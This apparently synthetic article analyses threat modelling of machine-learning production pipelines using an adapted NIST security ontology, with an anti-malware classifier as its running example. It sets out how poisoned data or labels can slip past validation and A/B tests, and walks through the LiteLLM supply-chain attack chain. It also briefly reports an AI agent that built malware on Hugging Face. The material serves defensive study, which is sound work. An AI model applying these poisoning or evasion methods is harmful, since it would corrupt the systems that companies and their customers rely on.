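# Threat Modelling of Machine-Learning Production Systems with the NIST Risk Ontology

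## Machine learning in production and the purpose of threat modelling

Threat modelling is the practice of examining a description of a system to work out what an attacker could do to it and what its owner should do in response. Security staff have long done this for networks and ordinary software. Machine learning complicates this because the system derives its decision rules from data rather than from programmers, and much of that data may come from strangers.

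*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) analyses threats to machine-learning systems in commercial use. It takes its concepts from an ontology, a fixed scheme of concepts and their relations, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had presented for judging the security risk of company networks. Six researchers, four at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and two at the Japanese company NEC, posted the preprint in July 2021 and revised it that October. The peer-reviewed version (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in September 2023.

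### A classifier that needs fresh data

A security company might sell a malware classifier, a program that decides whether a file is malicious or benign. To build it, the company collects many files and gives each one a *label*, "malicious" or "benign". It reduces every file to *features*, measurable properties such as the permissions an app requests or the system calls it makes while running. In *training*, an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a *model* to make the model's outputs match the labels as closely as it can. The company tests the model on labelled files that it kept out of training, then uses it to classify files that nobody has labelled. In this last stage, called *inference*, the model takes in a file's features and outputs a prediction.

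A classifier of this kind becomes outdated because of *concept drift*, a change over time in the statistical properties of the data compared with the data used to train the model. Malware drifts because its developers deliberately change it. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services, read the verdicts and revise the code until no scanner flags it. The usual remedy is *retraining*, in which experts periodically label a selection of new files, and the company adds these to the training set and trains the model again.

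In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much retraining improves accuracy. They took 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware, dated between 2005 and 2020, sorted each family by date and cut it into batches of 50. They then used four standard learning algorithms to tell one family from another. When trained only on the first batch, the best algorithm averaged 84% accuracy. When retrained on every batch, the best reached 97% and the worst 93%.

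The gap is probably too wide, because each model trained on only 60 files and the researchers chose its settings by its score on the test files. Choosing settings this way gives the constantly retrained models a new advantage at every batch. Still, the direction of the result is hard to doubt, so a company selling a malware classifier has to keep collecting files.

### What there is to protect

Security staff sort harm by the security property it damages. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), which US federal agencies use to rate their systems, defines three. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people see the information, *integrity* means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and *availability* means that users can access it reliably and in time. Agencies separately rate the damage from losing each property as low, moderate or high. A classifier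 that learned from public malware samples might rate low for the confidentiality of its training data and high for integrity, while a hospital's diagnostic model would rate high for both.

Machine learning stretches the definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A malware author can alter malware until a company's classifier calls it benign. The classifier has then failed at its task, although nobody has modified the company's information. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers this case by defining an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce the predictions the adversary wants.

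Availability can fail even while the servers are running. If the classifier flags half of a customer's legitimate software, the customer will switch it off, and Bitton and colleagues count many wrong predictions as a loss of availability. Confidentiality, which they and NIST call privacy in this setting, can fail without a break-in, since a model's outputs may reveal information about its training files or allow an outsider to build a working copy of the model.

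A threat model helps a team find such failures early enough to act on them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The answers inform design, testing and operation. Our imaginary company might accept labels only from sources it has vetted, or hold each new model back for a week. The first question matters a great deal because an analyst can find trouble only in the parts of the system that the description includes. If the company describes its product as a model that receives files and returns verdicts, nobody will ask who supplied the labels.

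### From the research pipeline to the production pipeline

A pipeline is the chain of steps from raw data to a working model. Bitton and colleagues contrast the pipeline of a researcher trying out an idea with the *production pipeline* that keeps a commercial service running. They based the comparison on Uber's Michelangelo and Google's TensorFlow Extended. Michelangelo has been in production use since 2016, according to Uber's *Michelangelo API Framework*. Baylor, Breck and colleagues described TensorFlow Extended from the inside in *TFX* (2017). Both platforms mainly serve predictive models, which perform tasks such as ranking apps or estimating when a meal will arrive. NIST judged in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial uses of AI.

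The table gives their comparison, with the opening that each difference offers an attacker.

| | Research pipeline | Production pipeline | Opening for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fixed, offline datasets | Live data at large scale | Supplying some of the data |
| Deployment | One computer | A cluster | More machines and shared databases to break into |
| Delivery | A trained model and a report | A prediction service with monitoring and frequent retraining | Querying the live model; repeated chances to influence the next one |
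| Orchestration | Manual steps | Automated steps | No person between tampered data and a live model |

Of the thirteen components compared, the research pipeline has six and the production pipeline has twelve. The only one missing from production is data analysis, in which a data scientist explores the data. This slightly overstates the difference, since Google's platform computes statistics on every dataset it receives. But those statistics are a poor substitute for a person opening a few files and noticing that they look odd.

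A researcher's training set is a folder on one machine, so an attacker who wants to tamper with it has to reach that machine or alter the data before the researcher downloads it. In production, anyone whose data the pipeline collects can contribute to the training set. Shapira and Rosenberg (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, pointed out that the constant need for fresh files from many sources gives attackers an opening. They *poisoned* a training set by planting corrupting files in it, to hide only the malware that carried their own marker. Detection of that malware fell from 99.23% to as low as zero, depending on how much they planted.

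Labels are exposed in the same way. Many developers take them from antivirus products, treating the products' verdicts on publicly submitted files as correct. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider who can only submit files can cause false labels, which then enter other people's training data. In a simulation with 13 antivirus engines, the resulting classifiers misclassified about 92% of the targeted files. The simulation assumed that developers would collect the planted files. On the real scanning service VirusTotal, the evidence was stronger for getting harmless software labelled as malware than for getting malware labelled as harmless.

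**Clusters and shared stores.** More machines mean more accounts and connections to defend, which is a familiar problem in network security, but sharing data between models is less familiar. Uber built a feature store, a database of prepared features for both training and serving, and reported that it held about 10,000 features available to teams across the company. As soon as the system computes some of these features, it sends them to both the database that live models read and the archive that supplies later training. Suppose the malware company keeps a similar store, and one feature records how many customers' machines held a given file last week. An attacker who inflates that number distorts today's verdicts and next month's model, perhaps in several products at once.

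A production model returns predictions to anyone who can send it a request, whereas a research model is used only by its researcher. Uber's busiest models handled more than 250,000 predictions a second, and a few thousand probing queries would be hard to notice in that traffic. Malware authors who test their work against public scanners can also test it against any commercial classifier they can buy or try out.

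Baylor and colleagues describe a platform that trained new ranking models every day for the app store Google Play. The platform checked that each new model loaded without crashing, then compared its prediction quality with a fixed threshold and with the model already in service. If the model failed, the platform withheld it and alerted the team. Otherwise, the platform deployed it automatically.

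If an attacker plants well-formed files in the malware company's training set, a pipeline like this one finds nothing wrong with them when it checks incoming data. The new model catches as much malware overall as the old one, so it also passes the comparison, and the servers load it without anyone having approved the change or had a reason to look. Yang and colleagues found that poisoning lowered their models' average F1 score, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, by at most 0.15 percentage points on clean test files.

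Google built its checks to catch bugs, and Baylor and colleagues describe their limits. Because training data change constantly, some change in a model's behaviour is normal, and thresholds tight enough to catch small shifts set off so many alerts that staff stop reading them. Loose thresholds caught most known bugs, though Baylor and colleagues concede that subtler ones may have gone unnoticed. A competent attacker would try to keep any changes small enough to escape detection. Few product teams turned the validation on when Google first offered it.

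Production is not always this automatic. At Uber, many teams wrote scripts to retrain and deploy models on a schedule, but data scientists and engineers triggered this process by hand for the UberEATS delivery-time models. Manual triggering offers some protection, but probably not much, because a person reading an accuracy report sees the same unremarkable averages that the software would check.

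Production pipelines also contain monitoring checks that research pipelines lack. Uber can log a share of its predictions and later compare them with what happened. This works well for meal deliveries, because the true delivery time is recorded when the meal arrives, but badly for malware, because a malicious file that the classifier misses may never be noticed. Berruz Chungata and colleagues observe that reliable performance figures are generally lacking in this field. They instead monitor incoming files for statistical change and retrain when the change crosses a threshold. An outsider who could submit enough unusual files might then influence when retraining happens.

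### What the earlier tools left out

Companies already had software for assessing risk when Bitton and colleagues began, and they make two complaints about it.

The first concerns tools for network risk. Their example is MulVAL, which works out how an attacker could move through a network. MulVAL represents each computer by its installed software, running services, file permissions and connections to other machines, but it can't represent what a file is for. An attacker who can write to a training file can influence the model's decisions and so affect every customer who relies on them, even on machines the attacker never touched. MulVAL treats this access the same as write access to any other file on that computer, so it misses the damage beyond that computer.

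Tools from machine-learning research have the opposite limitation. Libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contain attack algorithms, mostly for finding inputs that a model gets wrong, and measure how often those attacks succeed. They were not designed to measure risk, so they do not consider where the model runs or who can reach it. A test might show that an attack with full access to the malware classifier's parameters fools it nine times in ten. The company would still not know whether an outsider could obtain those parameters, or how much harm a wrong classification would do. Even with both kinds of tool, a company would have had no way to connect a stolen password to a corrupted model.

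### Assets, adversaries, threats, attacks

Bitton and colleagues make that connection in four steps. They first list the assets, or things worth protecting, in a typical production pipeline. They then describe possible adversaries by their access, knowledge and goals. Next, they identify the threats, which are the ways the system's security could fail. Finally, they review the attack techniques from published research that could bring about each threat. A severity score for attacks and an extension of MulVAL build on the result.

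In one pass through the steps for the malware classifier, the asset might be the training set. The adversary is a malware author who can submit files to a public scanning service and read the verdicts, has no login to the company's machines, and wants one particular program to go undetected. The threat is that the company deploys a corrupted model, and the attack technique is poisoning. Several poisoning techniques in the catalogue assume perfect knowledge of the target's pipeline, including the model's parameters. This adversary lacks that knowledge, so the company can set those techniques aside and focus on the ones an outsider can use.

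## The NIST security-risk ontology and its adapted form

Security staff often use "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" interchangeably. If one engineer files poisoned training data under threats and another under vulnerabilities, their lists will be hard to merge. An ontology avoids this confusion by defining a set of classes, such as *asset* and *vulnerability*, and the relations that can hold between their members.

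An ontology is a general scheme, without facts about any particular company. *Toward a Unified View of Cybersecurity Ontologies* (Gacitua and Diéguez-Rebolledo, 2026) distinguishes it from a knowledge graph, which is the same scheme filled with data. For example, the ontology includes a relation for one asset depending on another, and the malware company's knowledge graph would record that its classifier depends on its training set.

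### The 2010 scheme

Singhal and Wijesekera (2010), in *Ontologies for Modeling Enterprise Level Security Metrics*, wanted to help managers decide how to spend a limited security budget. Anoop Singhal worked at NIST and Duminda Wijesekera at George Mason University. They published the scheme as a short workshop abstract, so it never had the standing of an official NIST standard. It has five basic entities:

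- An *asset* is something the organisation plans to protect. It is the target of a threat and loses value if the threat succeeds.
- A *vulnerability* is a characteristic of an asset that makes it prone to attack and to loss or damage, such as a flaw in its design.
- A *threat* is a potential violation of security. Under the same heading, Singhal and Wijesekera define an *attack* as an assault that violates the system's security policy. An attack exploits vulnerabilities to realise a threat.
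- A *security mechanism* prevents a threat or reduces its impact. A firewall, for example, blocks bad traffic.
- *Risk* is an expectation of loss. The simplest way to quantify it is to multiply the expected loss by the likelihood of a successful attack.

"Expected loss" here has to mean the loss if an attack succeeds. If it already included the likelihood of a successful attack, multiplying by that likelihood would count it twice.

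The `value` property gives an asset a whole number, `depends` and `contains` link it to other assets, and `isVulnerableTo` links it to a vulnerability. In the malware company, the classifier depends on the training set, and the feature store contains the count of customers' machines that held a given file. Singhal and Wijesekera specify only the kinds of things each property connects, so analysts have to decide what counts as dependence.

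The ontology is written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard format that lets different programs read and share an ontology. Its underlying statements each have a subject, a property and an object, as in "classifier, depends, training set". Each property has a *domain*, the class its subjects belong to, and a *range*, the class its objects belong to. For example, `isVulnerableTo` has the domain Asset and the range Vulnerability.

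The format does not stop people from confusing the concepts. If an analyst records that the classifier `isVulnerableTo` poisoning, which is an attack, the software will accept the entry and infer from the property's range that poisoning is a vulnerability. It will detect a contradiction only if the ontology also declares that nothing can be both an attack and a vulnerability.

Once staff have entered their data, they can query it. One of the four example queries finds every asset worth more than 100,000 that has published but unpatched vulnerabilities. Another starts from a flaw in a shared software library and finds every affected product that uses the library. This second query suits machine learning well because, if the count of customers' machines replaced the library, the query would return every model that an attacker could mislead by inflating the count.

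Singhal and Singapogu (2012), in *Security Ontologies for Modeling Enterprise Level Risk Assessment*, presented a later version as work in progress, still covering threats and countermeasures. They applied it to a test network for an image-management application and generated security reports, but did not show that the reports help managers spend money better. Such evidence is scarce in general. Gacitua and Diéguez-Rebolledo reviewed 93 security ontologies and found gaps in both empirical validation and industrial use.

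Bitton and colleagues probably took the ontology from the 2010 paper, since the definitions in their preprint closely match its text. The preprint's reference list includes neither that paper nor the 2012 one. The nearest entry is a 2015 paper on network forensics that Singhal and Wijesekera wrote with Changwei Liu. The abstract of the published article credits the ontology to NIST without naming a paper.

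The ontology is different from three better-known NIST documents that readers could mistake for it. NIST SP 800-30 is a guide to risk assessment, and one of five standards to which Adach, Hänninen and Lundqvist map ontologies' concepts in *Security Ontologies*. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST AI 100-2 is the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that supplied the previous section's definition of an integrity violation.

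### What the adaptation adds and drops

Singhal later co-wrote *Attacks on ML Systems* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes risk frameworks built for company networks as "no longer very suitable" for machine-learning systems and proposes a new one. Bitton and colleagues had already adapted the NIST ontology rather than replacing it. Their version has seven entities, listed in the first seven rows of the table.

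| Concept | 2010 scheme | Adapted ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something the organisation plans to protect | Data, a component, a process or a service that the owner wants to protect |
| Vulnerability | A characteristic that makes an asset prone to attack | A property of an asset that makes it open to attack |
| Threat | A potential violation of security | A possible violation of integrity, availability or confidentiality |
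| Attack | An assault that violates security policy, defined under "threat" | An attack technique: a specific method of realising a threat |
| Attacker | No entity | A person, group or state that attacks the system |
| Capability | No entity | What the attacker can read, write or query, and what the attacker knows |
| Impact | Loss of value, with no entity of its own | The kind of security violation that the attacker wants to achieve |
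| Security mechanism | Entity | Dropped |
| Risk | Entity | Dropped |
| Asset value | Property of an asset | Dropped |
| Dependence between assets | Property of an asset | Dropped |

In the ontology, an attacker has capabilities. An attack technique requires some of those capabilities, exploits a vulnerability in an asset and realises a threat. The impact is a violation of integrity, availability or confidentiality.

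Capability is probably the most useful addition. In the 2010 scheme, an analyst has nowhere to record that an outsider can carry out one technique for fooling a classifier but not another that requires full knowledge of the pipeline.

Impact adds less because it identifies the type of harm but not its severity. An attack that causes wrong outputs counts as an integrity violation whether the target is a malware scanner or a film recommender.

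**Security mechanisms.** Gacitua and Diéguez-Rebolledo found that security ontologies consistently include five core entities: asset, threat, vulnerability, attack and countermeasure. The adapted ontology lacks only countermeasures. Bitton and colleagues list the defensive parts of a production pipeline, such as the component that validates incoming data, as assets. An analyst can therefore record that someone might tamper with the validation component, but not that the component makes poisoning harder. Another of the 2010 queries looks up which mechanisms would mitigate the vulnerabilities that a threat exploits, and what they cost. The adapted ontology has no data to answer it, although Bitton and colleagues do take into account whether a pipeline has data validation when they score severity.

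Without risk and asset value, an analyst can list what might go wrong but cannot say which problem to fund first. Severity scores and attack graphs later help with this ranking, but they sit outside the ontology. The loss of asset value is easier to excuse, because Singhal and Wijesekera admitted that no formal method existed for setting it. Still, even a rough figure would distinguish a training set of public malware samples from one containing customers' private files.

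The most damaging omission is the dependence between assets. In Bitton and colleagues' table of attacks, every poisoning technique targets either the model or the feature-selection component, even though the attacker carries it out by writing to training data. The table lists the data lake, which stores the raw data, and the feature store as targets only of attacks that leak information. An engineer responsible for the training data who looked up attacks on it would therefore find theft but not poisoning. A single `depends` link from the model to its training data would reveal the poisoning risk. Bitton and colleagues restore that link only when they extend MulVAL, the network-risk tool.

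### Four concepts in one classifier

The malware classifier shows how vulnerability, threat, attack technique and risk differ. Suppose its verdict on a malicious file often changes to "benign" when someone adds text copied from legitimate software. That sensitivity is the model's vulnerability. The threat is that the classifier will pass a malicious file as benign, and it exists even if nobody has tried to make that happen. One attack technique is for a malware author to buy the product, test hundreds of altered files and keep the changes that move the verdict towards "benign". If a successful attack would cost the company $2 million in lost customers, and the chance of one this year is 5%, the risk is $100,000.

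The company could respond in three ways, which affect different items on this list but leave the threat in place. A daily limit on submitted files slows the technique and lowers the likelihood of success, but the classifier remains just as sensitive to added text. Retraining on files with added text reduces the vulnerability. A second scanner on customers' machines might catch what the classifier misses, which lowers the loss but leaves the classifier just as easy to fool.

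Bitton and colleagues number their assets, capabilities, goals, threats and techniques, but give no numbered list of vulnerabilities, so the analyst has to infer each vulnerability from the techniques that exploit it. This is useful because several techniques can exploit the same vulnerability. All five evasion techniques in the catalogue exploit a model's openness to crafted inputs, so a company that blocks one of them still faces the other four.

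### Vulnerabilities without a patch

Bitton and colleagues call weaknesses of this kind *logical vulnerabilities*, because they come from inherent limits of the learning algorithm rather than programming mistakes. A model's susceptibility to crafted inputs easily meets the 2010 definition, since it is a characteristic that makes the model prone to attack. But Singhal and Wijesekera were thinking mainly of software flaws. They referred readers to public databases of such flaws, and two of their four queries search for vulnerabilities that still lack a patch.

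CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a note in March 2020 describing this openness as "a vulnerability in the algorithm". The note covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Suppose such a network, *f*, labels an input *x* as *y*. The attacker looks for an input *x′* that differs from *x* by less than some tolerance ε but that *f* labels as *y′*, a different label chosen by the attacker. A larger ε gives the attacker more inputs to choose from.

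CERT/CC knew of no practical solution to the weakness. Training the network on crafted inputs makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee safety. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, an attack took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time, so the degree of vulnerability varies.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt et al., 2020) uses the term "vulnerability" for any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. It distinguishes a *fix*, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a *mitigation*, which only reduces the impact.

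They also found precedents in cryptography. In the early 1990s, researchers discovered weaknesses in the DES encryption algorithm, and every protocol that used DES inherited them. MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files, has an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public list of security flaws, because two different files can have the same fingerprint. Patching individual programs could not fix MD5, so the remedy was to stop using it. Cryptographers also routinely treat weakness as a matter of degree, measured by the computation needed to break an algorithm.

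Users of MD5 could switch to a stronger algorithm, but a company that switches learning algorithms gains much less because, as Bitton and colleagues note, inputs crafted to fool one model often fool models trained with other algorithms.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the opposing case. It argues that openness to crafted inputs is a statistical property of models, so the model is working as designed and the fault lies with the application that fails to detect or limit hostile queries. NVIDIA adds that a CVE entry for each model would only repeat that all models share the weakness. It allows one possible exception, a backdoor deliberately planted through poisoned training data, because this affects a specific model file that users can identify. According to CVE Board minutes, the board's AI working group similarly held that most problems arise in the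 applications of models.

NVIDIA is right that thousands of identical entries would help nobody, but that is an objection only to one way of cataloguing. Its claim that the model works as designed is weaker, because a classifier that lets crafted malware through has failed at its task even if every calculation runs correctly. The company also cannot limit the queries of a malware author who runs a purchased copy on a private machine.

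Industry practice is too inconsistent to settle the dispute. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) from its policy on CVE entries. By contrast, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that more than 80% of model-specific flaws such as data poisoning and model extraction were eligible for reporting. Cisco reports that a companion list of weakness types includes recognition systems that inadequately handle adversarial changes to their inputs. According to Spring and colleagues, the CVE programme has no strict definition of a vulnerability and must accept a product owner's judgement that something is one. Absence from the CVE list is therefore poor evidence that a weakness falls outside the ontology.

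The reports that Singhal and Wijesekera wanted to generate pose a greater difficulty. A query for valuable assets with published but unpatched vulnerabilities would always return every valuable neural network the malware company owns, however much the company had hardened them. A yes-or-no relation like `isVulnerableTo` therefore needs to be supplemented with a measurement. The company could record how often a known attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries to the model, and repeat the test after each retraining.

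## The fifteen assets of a production pipeline

Every vulnerability belongs to an asset, so a company has to list its assets before it can look for vulnerabilities. Bitton and colleagues list fifteen for a typical production pipeline. A few are stores of data or models, and most of the others are programs and processes that work on them.

### One file's route through the pipeline

Suppose the anti-malware company collects an Android torch app that secretly copies the phone's text messages. The file first enters the *data lake*, which stores and processes raw data in bulk. *Data extraction* selects the file and joins it to data from other sources, such as how many customers' machines held it last week. *Data validation* checks the new data so that the model does not learn from faulty records. *Data preparation* cleans the record, turns it into features such as "asks to read text messages",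 and assigns it to the training, validation or test set. The *feature store* keeps those features ready for use.

*Data labelling* marks the app as malicious. It works on the raw file, so it can run alongside preparation. *Feature selection* chooses which features the model will use, perhaps keeping the text-message permission and dropping the file size. *Model training* runs the learning algorithm and produces the *model*, a file of learned numbers that the torch app has slightly influenced.

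The *model repository* stores that file with its version, settings and test results. *Offline evaluation* measures the model's performance on the test set, and *offline validation* checks whether the result beats a baseline. *Online validation*, also called A/B testing, runs the new model on a small share of live files and compares it with the current one. *Model serving* uses the better model to answer customers' requests. *Performance monitoring* checks for a decline in accuracy and can trigger another round of data collection and training.

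Bitton and colleagues define each asset by its function. The table applies their definitions to the malware company. It also shows who would usually write to each asset (change its contents, code or settings) and what an adversary could gain there.

| Asset | Usual writers | Gain from changing it | Gain from reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lake | Collection software, fed by anyone who submits a file | Poisoned training data | Customers' private files |
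| Data extraction | Data engineers | A malware family missing from the training data | The company's sources |
| Data validation | Data engineers | Abnormal records get through | How odd a record can look before the check rejects it |
| Data preparation | Data engineers | Distorted features, or test files leaked into training to inflate scores | The exact recipe for the features |
| Feature store | Preparation jobs and live data feeds | Wrong verdicts now and a worse model later | Training data in prepared form |
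| Data labelling | Analysts, labelling software, outside antivirus products | Malware labelled as benign | Which malware the company has recognised |
| Feature selection | Data scientists and their selection algorithm | The model ignores a telltale feature | Which features to disguise |
| Model training | Machine-learning engineers | A hidden rule in every new model | The algorithm and its settings |
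| Model | The training component | A substitute that passes chosen malware | A private copy to test malware against |
| Model repository | Training and evaluation components | An old, weak version returns to service | Every version and its test results |
| Offline evaluation | Machine-learning engineers | A bad model scores well | Which malware the model misses |
| Offline validation | Machine-learning engineers | A lower bar for deployment | How bad a model can be and still pass |
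| Online validation | Machine-learning engineers, with live files as input | The worse model wins | When a new model is on trial |
| Model serving | Deployment software | False verdicts, whatever the model computes | Customers' files and verdicts |
| Performance monitoring | Operations staff, with prediction logs as input | A hidden decline, or retraining at a chosen moment | Whether anyone has noticed the attack |

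Outsiders can influence the data lake, feature store, labelling, online validation and monitoring without breaking in, because these assets take in files or signals from strangers. Outsiders would need a stolen login, a software flaw or help from an employee to change any asset's code or settings.

### Checks that an attacker can disable

Data validation, offline evaluation, offline validation, online validation and monitoring are assets that also act as defences. An intruder who edits the offline validation settings might raise the share of malware that a new model is allowed to miss from 3% to 10%. The training data and the model file would show no sign of tampering, but the next bad model would go into service.

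Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in security and machine learning how much various features of a pipeline hinder an attacker. Their answers produced weights of 0.095 for A/B testing, 0.055 for data validation and 0.013 for a "naive" pipeline. An attack therefore gets a lower severity score if the pipeline includes A/B testing. The score would stay lower after an intruder switched the testing off, unless somebody noticed and updated it.

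An attacker might also defeat an A/B test without breaking in. Suppose the company runs the current model and a poisoned one on the same 10,000 live files, then works out the correct labels. The current model gets 9,700 right and the poisoned one 9,650, so the company should keep the current model. If the attacker adds 51 files that only the poisoned model gets right, the poisoned model wins 9,701 to 9,700.

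The attacker could prepare for this by planting similar files, with correct labels, in the data that only the new model has learned from. If the trial covers 5% of live traffic, the attacker would have to submit about 1,020 files to get 51 into the trial. The company could make this attack harder by requiring the winning model to lead by a clear margin and by counting near-identical files only once.

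Monitoring also matters because it can trigger retraining. An intruder who controls it could hide the drop in performance that would have exposed a bad model, or start retraining as soon as the poisoned files are in place.

### Eleven assets with no listed attack

Bitton and colleagues name only the model, feature selection, the data lake and the feature store as targets in their table of attacks. They leave out the other eleven assets, including all five checks and training, although they write that the adversary in a poisoning attack exploits the training procedure.

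The techniques come from published research, so a missing entry is weak evidence that an asset is safe. The entry may be missing only because the reviewed papers described attacks by their effect on the model. Corrupted labels, for instance, cause harm when the model learns from them.

The paper has a more serious gap in its treatment of ordinary break-ins. One of its techniques covers an intruder who enters the system and copies the training data or the model, but none covers an intruder who replaces the model with another. The paper lists a company deploying a corrupted model as a threat, but every technique it places under that threat works by poisoning. It also defines access to validation data as a capability, but no technique requires it.

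An analyst should therefore apply the method to all fifteen assets and write up the missing attacks. For offline validation, the adversary could be anyone who can edit its settings file, the threat is a corrupted model in service, and the technique is to lower the threshold a model must meet to pass. The company could respond by requiring a second person to approve changes to that file.

### Models and labels from outside

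The fifteen assets describe a pipeline that a company builds and runs itself. Many companies instead adapt a *pre-trained model*, one that somebody else has trained, to their own task. Bitton and colleagues consider public models only as a help to attackers, who can download and study the same model. They do not consider that a downloaded model might itself be malicious.

Hugging Face is a public hub where anyone can publish a model. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 of its public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Two of the five carried a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer, hidden after the last block of the model's weights.

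A supposed model may contain no working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case, found by the security company JFrog, in which the files were a program for stealing credentials. A settings file pointed the loading software to that program. If the user had allowed the model to run its own code, the program ran before the software looked for any weights. Hugging Face disabled the campaign's 13 repositories on the day they appeared, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

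The scan found only five malicious repositories in more than three million, but it took place two days after Hugging Face had disabled those 13, and a search for hidden programs would probably miss a backdoor in the learned parameters. Attackers also target the hub itself. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, reported a breach of its production infrastructure. A pre-trained model needs its own entry because strangers make it and it may contain code.

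The list already includes labelling as a component or process inside the pipeline, but an outside labelling firm brings its own staff, network and other clients. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cited unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Meta suspended its work with the firm, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

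Both accounts concern theft. An intruder at the labelling firm might also change a client's labels, which would be harder to notice because nothing would go missing.

Companies that host models and data create a similar exposure. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure provider with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the attackers in the second breach reached its development machines through a cloud provider that Fireworks used. The stolen material included datasets and customers' secrets, such as access keys.

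### Libraries and keys: the LiteLLM attacks

Mercor linked its breach to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public source of Python libraries. LiteLLM reported that they were available for about 40 minutes and traced them to Trivy, a security scanner it used, which attackers had compromised. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

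A second attack followed in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, set out how it happened:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but nobody did.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a token, a digital pass, for GitHub, the site that held LiteLLM's code. The token carried the organisation owner's rights over every repository.
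3. The attacker ran jobs on the automated build system that copied out its secrets, including tokens belonging to two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to redirect the release process to malicious code but could not get the change approved, so used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.
5. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up releases, although Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it anyway.

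LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have warned users. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Its malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

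If an engineer at the malware company had installed this version on the training server, the malware would have run at the start of the next Python training job. It could have taken the keys to the data lake, the feature store and the model repository. All three are among the fifteen assets, but the list has no entry for the library that carried the malware or for the keys.

Each key's entry should state what the key opens, when it expires and who is responsible for revoking it. Listing the key alone would not solve the problem. LiteLLM's staff had already identified the exposed key as one to revoke, but it still worked when the attacker used it 136 days later.

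### The asset list of December 2025

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) sort assets into five categories in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. The table lists these categories beside the fifteen pipeline assets. "Operational records" refers to the category they call MLOps metadata.

| Category | Examples | Nearest of the fifteen assets |
|---|---|---|
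| Data | Raw training data, people's ratings of a model's answers | Data lake, feature store |
| Model artefacts | Model design, learned numbers, compiled files | Model |
| Execution surface | Prediction interface, client software, hosted notebooks, registry entries | Model serving, model repository |
| Supply chain | Outside libraries, packaged software environments, build settings | None |
| Operational records | Experiment tracker, history of data and models, dashboards, audit logs | Performance monitoring, model repository |

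The supply-chain category covers LiteLLM. The operational records include failed experiments and *lineage*, the record of which data and code produced which model. Bitton and colleagues mention neither, though their model repository holds each model's settings and performance. An attacker who read about failed experiments could learn which defences the company tried and abandoned. Altering the lineage could hamper the clean-up after a poisoning attack. The company might find the planted files but be unable to tell which models were trained on them, so it would have to withdraw every model or risk leaving a corrupted one in service.

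Audit logs matter too. Wang believes the October attacker used several people's tokens because using only the owner's would have left conspicuous log entries.

Nine of the fifteen assets have no clear place in the five categories: extraction, data validation, preparation, labelling, feature selection, training, and the three steps that test a new model. Foundjem and colleagues mostly list files, records and interfaces rather than the steps that process data. An analyst who relied on their categories could easily overlook an intruder who lowered the passing threshold in offline validation.

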